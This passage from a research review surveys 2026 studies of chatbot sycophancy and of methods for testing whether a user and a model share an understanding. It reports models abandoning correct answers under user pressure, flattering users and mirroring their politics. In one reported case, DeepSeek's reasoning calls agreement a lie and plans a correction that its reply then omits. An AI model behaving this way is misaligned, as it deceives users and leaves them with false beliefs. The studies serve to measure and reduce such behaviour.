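Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, let the argument run for up to 25 turns, with a simulated user that responds to what the model has just said. They used 100 questions containing a false fact and 100 containing a stereotype. Each turn has three steps:

1. The model replies to the latest message.
2. A model judge scores how firmly the reply keeps to the right position, from 4 for holding it and rejecting the false belief down to 0 for a collapse.
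3. If the model has not collapsed, the simulated user picks one of 24 tactics, such as an appeal to emotion, and writes a one-sentence challenge.

The simulated user never concedes and must make a new argument each time. In one conversation, it claims that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explains that the sensors detect metal. The model still firmly defends this answer at turn 9 but concedes at turn 12.

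A collapse requires the model to assert the false belief in its own voice, without conditions. This strict standard misses some bad advice. For example, the judge did not count it as a collapse when the model told a traveller that he need not believe everyone in a country was out to get him, "but you should act as if they are".

| Model | False facts: wrong at first reply | False facts: of the rest, gave way by turn 5 → 25 | Stereotypes: gave way by turn 5 → 25 |
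|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 48% → 97% | 41% → 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 46% → 91% | 30% → 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 40% → 73% | 9% → 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 23% → 64% | 0% → 20% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 37 | 32% → 84% | 17% → 44% |

The published collapse rates for false facts include questions the model got wrong in its first reply. After five turns, the rate is 57% for Olmo, a small open model, and 51% for Gemini. But Olmo had got 37 of those questions wrong before the user applied any pressure, and it gave way on fewer of the questions it first got right than Gemini did.

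Tang and colleagues report that collapse rates rise with the length of the conversation. The rates can only rise, because a conversation ends when the model collapses, leaving it no chance to recover. This would set the repair rate to zero in the formula for misreadings that level off. A more informative figure is the chance that a model that has not yet collapsed will do so over the next five turns. On false facts, that chance fell from 52% after turn 5 to 20% after turn 20 for DeepSeek, from 34% to 7% for Claude, and from 27% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Longer conversations gave the user more attempts, but later attempts were less likely to succeed, possibly just because the remaining questions were the ones on which the models were hardest to persuade.

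The rates also depend on the simulated user's persistence and skill. With SYCON Bench's fixed messages, DeepSeek collapsed on 20% of the false facts within five turns, compared with 50% under the adaptive user. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user instead of the more capable Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek's 25-turn rate fell from 92% to 75%. Few real users would argue about one of these facts for 25 turns.

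The model may sometimes be persuaded by skilled argument, which would not be sycophancy, but the results for different tactics suggest that persuasion is only part of the explanation. The model's position weakened on 44.3% of the turns in which the user appealed to emotion, compared with 21.6% of those with plain disagreement and 20.0% of those with faulty logic. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when the model's position was already weakening. Even so, a user's distress is not evidence for a claim such as "traffic lights weigh cars".

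### Knowing better and giving way

Four of the models in SPINE produce reasoning that researchers can read. When DeepSeek gives in during the traffic-light conversation, its reasoning describes agreeing as a lie and includes a plan to add a correction, but the reply leaves the correction out.

Tang and colleagues used another model, Claude Fable 5, to check whether the reasoning still contained the correct position at each collapse. It did in 83% of Gemini's collapses on false facts and 87% of those on stereotypes, and in 83% and 84% of DeepSeek's. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5 were 50% and 65%, but Sonnet often collapsed without writing any reasoning, which left only 52 collapses on false facts and 17 on stereotypes to examine.

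These counts again include questions that the model got wrong in its first reply, and some of those errors may not have come from ignorance either. A version of Olmo trained to reason got 37 false-fact questions wrong in its first reply and gave way later on another 51. The correct fact appeared in its reasoning in 57 of these 88 cases. Since it gave way later in only 51 cases, at least six of the 57 must be cases where the reasoning contained the fact but the first reply failed to give it.

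Reasoning text is imperfect evidence because it may include a correct fact only to argue against it, and it doesn't fully record how the model arrives at a reply. But reasoning like DeepSeek's, in which the model plans a correction and then drops it, is hard to explain as misunderstanding the user or as honest persuasion.

### When the user is right

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score in SYCON's debates. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object in *FIGS* that counting changes of answer treats stubbornness as success, because the user in these debates never offers a valid reason to change.

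In their example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. The model should keep its answer that nobody has shown intent if the team lead says only "I need you to take my side", but should change it if the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits doing so on purpose.

To test the objection, Pulipaka and colleagues applied SYCON's judge to 55 conversations in which the user brings valid new evidence partway through. The assistant was GPT-5.6 Luna. Any reply that took a different side from the assistant's first answer counted as a flip. They then compared the flips with the verdicts of their own model judge, which reads the whole conversation.

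| | No sycophancy, according to the FIGS judge | Sycophancy, according to the FIGS judge |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one flip** | 14 | 11 |
| **No flip** | 21 | 9 |

The 14 flips in the first column were correct responses to the evidence. In the nine conversations at the bottom right, the assistant steadily accommodated the user without changing sides. Even when a flip and a fault occurred together, the fault was something other than the flip, such as undeserved praise. SYCON's judge was not designed for these conversations, but they show that a flip is poor evidence of sycophancy when the user might be right.

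The choice of grader can affect the results as much as the definition of sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues also repeated part of SycEval, an earlier test that counts any change in whether an answer is correct as sycophancy. When GPT-4o graded the answers, 93 of 400 exchanges counted as sycophantic. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers, 40 did, and in nine of those the assistant had corrected its own mistake.

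FIGS has 500 scenarios, each with five user messages and five replies. It scores sycophancy separately from whether the model responds properly to the person. For example, a model can respond properly by acknowledging that the team lead is frustrated, without agreeing that the colleague acted deliberately.

In the researchers' own tests with an ordinary prompt, the share of scenarios with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. The most common failure was yielding to pressure after taking a sound position. About two thirds of the failures were minor, such as a clause of excessive praise. These rates are for difficult cases, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that another model had failed.

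Pulipaka and colleagues point out that 94% of the failures came after the first reply. But four of the five replies come after the first, so 80% of failures would fall there if they were spread evenly, and much of the pressure in the scenarios comes later. The figure is a good reason to test more than one turn, but it is weak evidence that models become less resistant to pressure as a conversation continues.

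Prompting models to put accuracy first reduced sycophantic failures to 7.4% for Gemini and 3.1% for Astra, but the models more often ignored or distorted what users had said about themselves. These failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini and from 0.9% to 15.5% for Astra. A third prompt, which called for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, reduced sycophantic failures to 24.9% for Gemini and 8.2% for Astra without increasing the other failures, though the researchers had tuned it against their own scoring rules.

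FIGS tested eight models under two prompts, and its judge never recorded a failure to update on good evidence, the kind of stubbornness its designers had worried about. The models may be good at updating, or the evidence in the scenarios may be too obvious to miss.

### What the model knows about the user

A user who never argues may still get sycophantic answers if the model can infer what they would like to hear. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Over two weeks, 38 students at US colleges each asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini about 90 of their normal questions. The researchers then gave models either a student's whole conversation history or a memory profile distilled from it, and measured two kinds of sycophancy.

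Agreement sycophancy means being too affirming or flattering. The models gave advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. Each story ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and a reply counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user had done anything wrong.

Perspective sycophancy means mirroring the user's outlook too closely. In this test, the models explained a possible US policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics. A model could tell a conservative student that he was wrong to insult his roommate and still explain immigration policy from a conservative standpoint.

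The table shows the results for agreement sycophancy. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

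For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the long conversations it was based on. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information in the profile.

GPT 5.1 was the exception. Without any context, 41% of its replies found no fault with the user, and giving it more information about the user did not significantly raise that rate. A different way of personalising its replies might have raised it.

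The changes are less precise than they look. The statistical model allows the effect of context to differ by gender and politics, so each figure strictly applies only to the eight students who were neither men nor liberals. The differences between groups were not significant, but 38 people are too few to rule them out. Llama's results also leave out 38% of the students' histories, because those histories made the model produce gibberish.

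Perspective sycophancy, or mirroring a user's views, requires some understanding of the user, which flattery does not. Across the two models tested, adding a student's conversations did not significantly change how well the explanations matched the student's politics. The match improved only when the model had inferred those politics correctly. On a four-point scale, a model with a very accurate picture of the student scored about a quarter to half a point higher than one that had made no inference.

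### A matching profile and 32,000 tokens of mathematics

The Meta study separates the effect of a profile from the effect of length. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a claim that a model might endorse, and gave them to 14 models. They counted a reply as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The models received the messages either alone or after a one-paragraph profile, a conversation of 32,000 tokens (pieces of words), or both.

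| What came before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A profile of the same user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with a user, but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A profile of a different user | Little change |
| A long technical conversation | −1.45 |

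The technical conversation consisted of unrelated questions and answers on mathematics, science and programming. Adding it slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, and placing it between the profile and the user's message removed much of the profile's effect. A profile therefore seems to matter most when it is relevant and close to the question.

All 14 models agreed more when given a matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. On average, the user's manner made a larger difference than the profile did. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those from users who seemed open to it.

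The experiment tested the effect of a profile under favourable conditions. The researchers wrote each message to suit its invented user, so a matching profile was more relevant than most stored memories would be. Each model also wrote only one reply, so it read the long conversations rather than taking part in them.

### Adviser or opponent

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that the effect of a user profile depends on the model's role. They gave nine models profiles with randomly chosen traits, such as age, education and personality, and no instruction on how to use them. A model judge compared each reply with one written without a profile and chose which showed more of a given quality. If the judge picked the replies written with a profile 50% of the time, the profile made no difference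 on that quality.

| The model's task | Quality | Chosen reply was the one with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | More emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | More acceptance of the user's view of the problem | 26.8% |
| Judging who was at fault | More emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Judging who was at fault | Difference in assigning responsibility | 50.3% |
| Debate, after the user disagrees | More openness to the user's opinion | 72.6% |

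The replies became warmer in both kinds of advice, but when the model acted as an adviser, it was more likely to challenge how the user saw the problem. It was more likely to yield in a debate.

Kelley and Riedl describe the change in personal advice as greater independence, because the models used the user's traits to suggest another way of looking at the problem. The advice was not necessarily better, since the traits came from a random profile unrelated to the person who wrote the question. A model that disagrees with an anxious user by telling them the real problem is their anxiety may have misunderstood them.

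The result on responsibility seems to contradict Jain and colleagues, whose models found much less fault with users after reading their profiles. Both studies used stories from the same forum, but Jain and colleagues used profiles of real people and told the models to personalise, while Kelley and Riedl paired stories with random profiles and gave no such instruction. These differences may explain the conflicting results. In the Meta study, a profile of the wrong user also had little effect. But the two studies also used different models, so this explanation remains untested.

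Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates between two copies of Qwen3 235B. The defending copy abandoned its position more often as the rounds went on. Giving it a profile of its opponent did not significantly change this, but it abandoned its position more often when the opponent used that profile to argue from invented personal experience. Those messages contained different arguments, so some of the additional changes may reflect persuasion rather than sycophancy.

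### Length or content?

Most of this evidence suggests that sycophancy depends more on the content of the context than on its length. One matching paragraph raised inappropriate agreement, while 32,000 tokens of technical material lowered it. Kelley and Riedl found that a few demographic details made Qwen3 235B more susceptible to the user's opinion, while neutral text in place of a profile did not.

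The main opposing evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, who also gave their models long conversations unrelated to the student. Agreement sycophancy rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. Llama again produced gibberish with many of these conversations, so the researchers excluded 55% of them. Length may have caused the rise in the other two models, but the content may also have caused it, because ChatGPT wrote the conversations and its helpful manner may have encouraged the models to respond in the same way.

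Each additional turn also gives the user a chance to pressure the model or to reveal something it can later flatter. A long conversation about algebra offers few such chances, which may be why the *Delusional Spirals* logs, full of personal and grandiose talk, look so different from a long tutoring session.

### Misunderstanding, or giving way?

These results belong in different cells of the earlier table of understanding and agreement. In some, the model had what it needed to disagree but gave in, while others don't establish what the model had understood.

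| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The correct fact is in the reasoning, but the reply agrees with the user (Tang and colleagues) | The model understood and gave way |
| The first reply is wrong (Tang and colleagues) | Often a gap in knowledge, not a misreading of the user |
| The model changes sides under pressure (Hong and colleagues) | It gave way or was persuaded |
| Political mirroring rises when the model infers the user's views correctly (Jain and colleagues) | The model understood the user, though the mirroring may be harmless |
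| A profile raises agreement with bad claims (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | Probably giving way, where the same model objected without the profile |
| The reply distorts what the user said about themselves (Pulipaka and colleagues) | The model misunderstood the user, or ignored them |

Only the last row directly concerns hidden misunderstanding. The instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model, but in the scenarios designed to test how models respond to the person, it also raised the share of conversations in which the model misrepresented the user from 2% to 15%. A prompt that reduces sycophancy may therefore make a model more likely to misrepresent the user.

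The pressure tests show little about how often models misread their users, because the claims in them are so plain. DeepSeek, for example, did not need to ask what the user meant by "weight". But a model that gives way can still leave the user with a false belief about the common ground, as the father did when he didn't correct his friend about the baby's sex. The user in the traffic-light conversation has good reason to think that the model now shares his belief, although in its reasoning the model describes agreeing with him as a lie.

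## Ways to test whether understanding is shared

In the traffic-light conversation, the user was wrong about what the model had accepted, but he could not have known this from its reply. Matching games have a right answer to check against, but most conversations don't, so researchers have tried to test for shared understanding with outside judges, measures of wording, logical rules, restatements and test questions.

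### Outside judges

The easiest test to run is to show a language model the transcript and ask whether the speakers understand each other. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, tried this on the MapTask, using their earlier labels of which landmark each speaker had in mind. The model read a dialogue with one expression marked, such as "the parked van", and answered yes or no to whether both speakers currently meant the same thing by it. The right answer was yes for 72.1% of the 13,077 expressions. A "no" could mean either that the speakers had different landmarks in mind or that the listener had not yet linked the phrase to any landmark.

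The researchers varied how much the judge saw. The excerpt of dialogue started either at the beginning of the conversation or at the current stretch of the route, and it ended either at the marked line or at the end of that stretch. Along with the excerpt, the judge saw either no map, one map, both maps, a written description of both, blank images, or maps from an unrelated pair. Most of the results come from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that takes images as well as text.

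The table shows how often it was right when it had read the dialogue from the beginning to the end of the current stretch.

| Map information | Speakers aligned (9,435) | Listener not yet sure (3,403) | Misunderstanding (239) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 69.1% | 47.3% |
| Both maps | 82.2% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| Giver's map only | 87.9% | 44.1% | 37.2% |
| Follower's map only | 87.2% | 41.9% | 25.5% |
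| Blank images | 22.0% | 91.3% | 86.6% |

With both maps, the judge's overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 73.7%, but always answering yes would score 72.1%. The judge improved by answering yes more often, which raised its accuracy on the aligned cases and lowered it on the others. It also saw the dialogue after the marked line. When the dialogue stopped at that line, as it would for a judge monitoring a live conversation, accuracy with both maps was 69.4%.

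The judge's approval was of very little use for finding hidden misunderstandings. The table's figures imply that when the model had both maps and approved an expression, the chance that the speakers had misunderstood each other was still about 1.4%, compared with 1.8% for any expression in the collection.

Seeing both maps can mislead a judge because they show what the speakers could share, and the speakers may not have established any of it. In one example, similar to the two vast meadows, the giver means the upper of two parked vans, but the follower's map has only the lower one, so the follower thinks the giver means that one. A judge who sees a parked van on both maps may count this as a match. To avoid this mistake, the judge has to work out what the giver's words would mean to someone who had only the follower's map. Showing the judge only the follower's map produced the worst score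 on misunderstandings, perhaps because that map doesn't show the second van.

Written descriptions of the maps biased the model towards yes almost as strongly as the pictures did, so the bias came from the information rather than the images. With blank images it mostly answered no, which explains its high score on misunderstandings in that row. Not all of the four other models showed this bias. Qwen3-VL-4B answered yes less often when it had the maps, and Gemma 3 12B rarely answered yes at all. All five were small models without reasoning, and the labels they had to match came from GPT-5, which also makes errors. A stronger judge might do better, though GPT-5 missed the pair who confused the start of the route with its end.

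### Questions that bring out a hidden disagreement

*Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show why a judge can miss a misunderstanding in any transcript. A technical lead tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it", and the engineer agrees. The lead means the Torch in the client's old code, which uses the language Lua, but the engineer spends the week on PyTorch, its modern counterpart. Neither person hesitates or contradicts the other, so the transcript shows no sign of the misunderstanding.

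Their method leaves the verdict to the participants:

1. A model reads the transcript and each person's public role, and writes a few multiple-choice questions about what should happen next.
2. Each participant answers alone.
3. Software checks whether they chose different options.
4. A filter discards questions on which the difference comes from unclear wording, repeats an earlier question, or concerns something the participants had openly debated.

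To measure how well models write such questions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 300 test conversations between two characters with private goals and assumptions. It planted disagreements that the characters never discussed. Gemini 3 Flash then answered the questions as each character. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for finding the planted disagreements.

| Model | Listing disagreements directly | Writing questions | Writing questions, with the characters' private goals and assumptions |
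|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2 | 49.5 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8 | 43.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3 | 28.0 | 75.8 |

All nine models tested did better by writing questions than by naming the disagreements themselves. The last column shows that they were held back by not knowing what each character privately wanted. A small model given this information beat every larger model that had only the transcript. Better reasoning can help a judge guess what participants have left unsaid, but participants can supply that information by answering questions.

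GPT-5.4 wrote the conversations and filtered the questions, so familiarity with the material may partly explain its lead among the untrained models. The trial with real people is more convincing. After 18 working meetings, 43 participants answered questions from three models without knowing which model had written them. They then marked whether each difference in their answers was a real disagreement that had not come up in the meeting. A version of Qwen3-8B trained for the task found 2.89 such disagreements per meeting, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4, and participants confirmed about 94% of the differences found by each model. Together the three models found 87 distinct disagreements, almost five per meeting. The best model found only 53% of these, and the number missed by all three is unknown.

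Two people who give different answers would now choose different things, but they didn't necessarily misunderstand each other during the meeting. The group may have left the matter open, or one of them may have formed a view only on reading the options. Some differences may also be noise, since people in the study of concepts such as "finch" changed their answer to a repeated question 12% of the time. In the artificial conversations, only 24.2% of the disagreements were over what a term means, and most of the rest concerned criteria, scope, assumptions or procedure.

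The questions can still be useful. Liu and colleagues also gave them to teams of AI agents that had to pool information to solve a problem. The teams reached a correct answer 24.6% of the time with ordinary discussion, 26.2% when asked to reconsider whether they still disagreed, and 35.4% when they discussed the differences that the trained model's questions had revealed.

### Distance between sentences

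Another approach ignores what the speakers would do and measures how similar their sentences are. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a piece of text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Treating two lists **a** and **b** as arrows in space, researchers usually compare their directions:

distance = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

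*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) applied this to spoken conversations in which GPT-4o and people in the UK discussed whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The researchers either told GPT-4o to defend one of these positions or gave it no position. They converted each turn into 384 numbers and measured its distance from two reference points: the opening turns of both speakers, and everything the user said throughout the conversation.

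Users moved further from the opening than GPT-4o did. When GPT-4o had to argue that feminism had gone too far, the conversation kept drifting away from its opening, although GPT-4o began to move towards the user in later turns. Frantzi and colleagues interpret this as local accommodation without a coherent overall argument. They call the analysis exploratory, and the estimates for turns 40 to 60 are very uncertain. The reference point for the user also includes what users said late in the conversation, so GPT-4o looks closer to a user who picks up its phrases.

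These distances don't measure what either party has committed to. We can see this by using a crude embedding that counts each word once to compare the sentence "The plan is conservative because it includes a reserve" with two others.

| Second sentence | Words in common | Distance | Same commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The plan is conservative because it excludes a reserve" | 8 of 9 | 0.11 | No |
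| "Keep a cushion for overruns" | 1 | 0.85 | Yes |

The sentence with the opposite commitment comes out much closer. Modern embeddings do better because they represent "cushion" and "reserve" as related, which would bring the third sentence nearer. But the first two sentences still share a topic and almost all their words, so the distance between them may well be small.

The party conversation is harder still. Suppose the user and the model both write "the plan is still conservative". If the software converts each turn into numbers separately, as Frantzi and colleagues did, the two sentences get the same numbers and the distance between them is zero, even if the user and the model mean different things. A better embedding can change that only if it also takes in what each party said and did elsewhere.

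The study gives another reason not to rely on asking users whether they and the model agree. Another model labelled 87% to 98% of the conversations as sycophantic, depending on the position GPT-4o had to take. Users felt more aligned with GPT-4o in those conversations, and the association was stronger when GPT-4o had a position to defend. But sycophancy had no detectable association with how far users' opinions moved.

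### Tracking beliefs by rule

A more explicit method is to keep a list of what each person has accepted and update it as they talk. Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) did this in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* with groups building a Lego structure. Three directors each saw only one side of the target, so they had to pool what they knew. Only a fourth person, the builder, could touch the blocks.

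The tracker treats people as believing whatever they see, act on or say. For example, when Director 2 says that a small blue block is next to a green one, the tracker records that Director 2 believes it. Once at least two people accept a statement, the tracker adds it to their common ground. If one of them expresses doubt, the tracker removes that person from the entry. If someone denies the statement, the tracker deletes the entry.

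Zhu and colleagues tested the rules and three language models on nine groups. They scored overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of items two lists share, divided by their combined length. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. The table gives the scores for whole conversations.

| Comparison | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | GPT-5-mini or GPT-5 | The rules |
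|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted structure against the one the group built | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Predicted common ground against that of the rules | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.36 | – |

The low scores in the second row don't show that the models misjudged what the groups believed, because the rules recovered little of the structure, and Qwen, which recovered the most, agreed with the rules the least. Two people labelled each speaker's beliefs and agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.81), but Zhu and colleagues never scored the models directly against those labels. So it is still unknown how models compare with human annotators at this task.

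One group failed to build the target, and for that group the common ground listed by Qwen and GPT perfectly matched what the rules yielded. The members were so confused that the rules yielded little common ground, and the models also produced short or empty lists. This is some evidence, from only one group, that models can recognise when a group shares almost nothing.

With rules, anyone can see why an entry is on the list, but rules work poorly when one phrase has two meanings. In the party conversation, the rule that people believe what they say would put "the budget is conservative" in the common ground, because both participants said it. The Lego tracker needs unambiguous entries, such as the position of a numbered block. To get them, the software replaced phrases such as "the red one" with a particular block, partly by checking which block the builder used next. If the director had meant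 another red block, this step could erase the misunderstanding before the rules were applied.

### Restatement in one's own words

A person can also ask the other party to explain what they have understood. Doctors and nurses call this teach-back. The patient explains the instructions in their own words, and the clinician corrects any error and asks again. If a patient who was told "two tablets twice a day" says "so I take two a day", the clinician can catch a mistake that "yes, I understand" would have hidden.

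The same request works in a chat, where a user might ask the model what "conservative" means here. If the model answers "leave a margin in case prices rise", the user can correct it at once if they meant something else. If it answers "be careful with the money", the user can't tell which reading it has adopted, because that answer fits both. A good restatement has to be specific enough to conflict with one of the readings.

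Even a precise and correct restatement is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person. The reason, according to Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, is that human misunderstandings are few and regular, so a handful of well-chosen questions, which they call a keystone, can rule them all out. For example, someone who wrongly thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make that same mistake both when defining a haiku and when writing one.

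In their notation, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if it is as small as possible and meets this condition:

if *f* is an interpretation that a human might have, and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

The condition covers only human interpretations, so a model whose mistakes follow another pattern could answer every question in *S* correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a blank in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly answers that the word doesn't rhyme.

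Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to write an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also got about 28% of the questions wrong when asked to classify examples. The published failure rate for classification is 55% because the researchers doubled it, so that random guessing would have a failure rate of 100%.

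No people took these tests. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from sample failures that a person who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet and would struggle to write one in iambic pentameter. The gap between models and people may therefore be smaller than the paper claims. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, though the problem has not disappeared since. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, gave eight models the knowledge they needed to answer each question, and they still scored only 63% to 94% on the questions that required the most application.

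*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) accepts the gap but objects to calling the understanding an illusion. It argues that a model that can explain a rhyme scheme and spot a faulty rhyme has some of the abilities that make up understanding, though they are less closely connected than in a person. On either account, explaining a term and applying it are separate abilities in a model, so a user who cares about how the model applies a term has to test that. A wrong restatement is a clear warning, but a correct one doesn't show that the model will use the term that way when it writes the budget.

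### Discriminating cases

A discriminating case is the most direct test. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the plausible readings of the word or request.
2. Find a case, within the task, on which they disagree.
3. Get each party's answer before either has seen the other's.
4. Compare the answers.

For the party, the user could ask the model what "keep the budget conservative" requires if the quotes reach £6,000. A model that takes "conservative" to mean low spending should look for cuts, while one that takes it to mean cautious should add the 25% reserve and arrive at £7,500. Asking before anyone pays a deposit reveals the difference before it costs money.

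The third step takes some care in a chat, because a question like "You'd cut costs at £6,000, wouldn't you?" gives the model the expected answer. The user should settle on an answer first, keep it out of the chat and ask in neutral words. Asking in a copy of the conversation is even better, because the question then can't influence later turns. The copy has to include the earlier messages, since a new chat would test how the model reads the phrase without ten turns about deposits. A few runs give a more reliable answer than one.

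Test questions should separate understanding from agreement. Asking "What does my instruction require at £6,000?" checks how the model interprets the user, while asking "What would you do?" also requests its advice. If the model says that the instruction requires cuts but recommends a reserve, it has understood the user and disagrees. The user can also check by asking the model to revise the actual budget for quotes of £6,000, since models' actions don't always match their stated choices.

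Liu and colleagues' questions for meetings come closest to a tested version of this procedure. Participants answered independently, and software compared their answers. But the trials covered conversations among people or among AI agents, not between a person and the model helping them. The model that wrote the questions also never had to list the competing interpretations, the step where the method is most likely to fail.

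A test case can rule out only the interpretations that someone thought of. Suppose the user says "conservative" to mean no more than £5,000, but the model takes it to mean as cheap as possible.

| Reading of "conservative" | If quotes reach £6,000 | If quotes reach £4,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Spend as little as possible | Cut costs | Keep cutting |
| Stay under £5,000 | Cut costs | Stop cutting |
| Leave room for surprises | Add a reserve of £1,500 | Add a reserve of £1,125 |

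The user and the model would both answer "cut costs" at £6,000, and the user would conclude that they agree. The model might then replace an affordable band with a playlist. A second case, at £4,500, would reveal the difference, but only someone who had thought of the ceiling would know to ask about it. Mancoridis and colleagues found the same weakness with concepts. When they required models to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition, the models' later answers improved only modestly.

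Asking a model to list the plausible readings of a request may help, but the list will probably have gaps. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning off, were better at judging whether an answer was acceptable than at listing all the acceptable answers, especially for code. The study didn't test readings of a request, but the same may be true of them. A model might then leave out a reading that it would recognise as plausible if someone suggested it, so suggestions from several people or models should catch more readings than a single list would.

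The table compares the methods. Its last column gives the failure most likely to leave a misunderstanding hidden.

| Method | What it observes | What it can establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside judge | The transcript, and sometimes what each party could see | That the text contains signs of trouble | It takes what the parties could share for what they do share |
| Questions written by a model | Each participant's separate choices | That they would now choose differently on a particular point | It misses points that the model didn't ask about |
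| Embedding distance | The similarity of the wording | That the parties are on the same topic or using similar language | Identical words with different meanings score as a perfect match |
| Rule-based tracking | Statements, gestures and actions | Who has accepted which unambiguous statement | It records agreement on a phrase as agreement on its meaning |
| Restatement | An explanation in other words | That the party can state the right meaning | The explanation fits both readings, or the party doesn't apply it |
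| Discriminating case | Both parties' independent answers to one case | That they differ, or that they agree on that case | The real difference is a reading that nobody listed |

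## Trials of clarifying questions, reminders and other remedies

Some of the trials described so far cannot show whether a remedy brought the model's reading closer to the user's or only made the user feel understood. The RIFTS forecaster made a model ask more questions, but the test ended before anyone answered them. Goal reminders slowed drift by repeating words that the model might have misread from the start. The mediator did better because it raised the share of correct answers.

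### What a clarifying question does to the user

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how clarifying questions affect the people who answer them. They recruited 180 people online. Half used an assistant that asked two questions before replying, and half used one that replied straight away. Each person worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or arranging a group dinner.

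Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with an open preference. For the lock, the brief required installation within a week but did not specify whether the user would install it or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts, and its reply followed the answers. For the remaining part, the software picked a preference at random.

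The researchers wrote the replies in advance with a language model and planted errors in some of them. Each person saw one reply that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For people who had answered questions, one error was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it had not asked about. For example, someone who chose to install the lock himself might get a lock he could install, but with a two-week delivery time. The brief stayed on the screen, so people could find the error by comparing the brief with the reply, but only six of 21 people in a pilot spotted a broken requirement.

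Zheng and colleagues recorded how long people spent on each reply, whether they opened its sources, which paragraphs they wanted changed and what they asked the assistant to do. At the end, people rated the assistant, and the researchers revealed the errors and asked who had noticed them. The table covers only the replies that contained an error.

| | No questions | Error in a part the assistant asked about | Error in the part it did not ask about |
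|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole reply | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the error in a request | 38% | 23% | 37% |
| Later reported having noticed it | 50% | 37% | 43% |

The questions seem to have done harm only on the matters they covered. On other matters, people who had answered questions caught errors about as often as people who had not. Across both kinds of error, 30% of those who answered questions named the error, compared with 38% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between 23% and 37% is better supported (*p* = 0.019).

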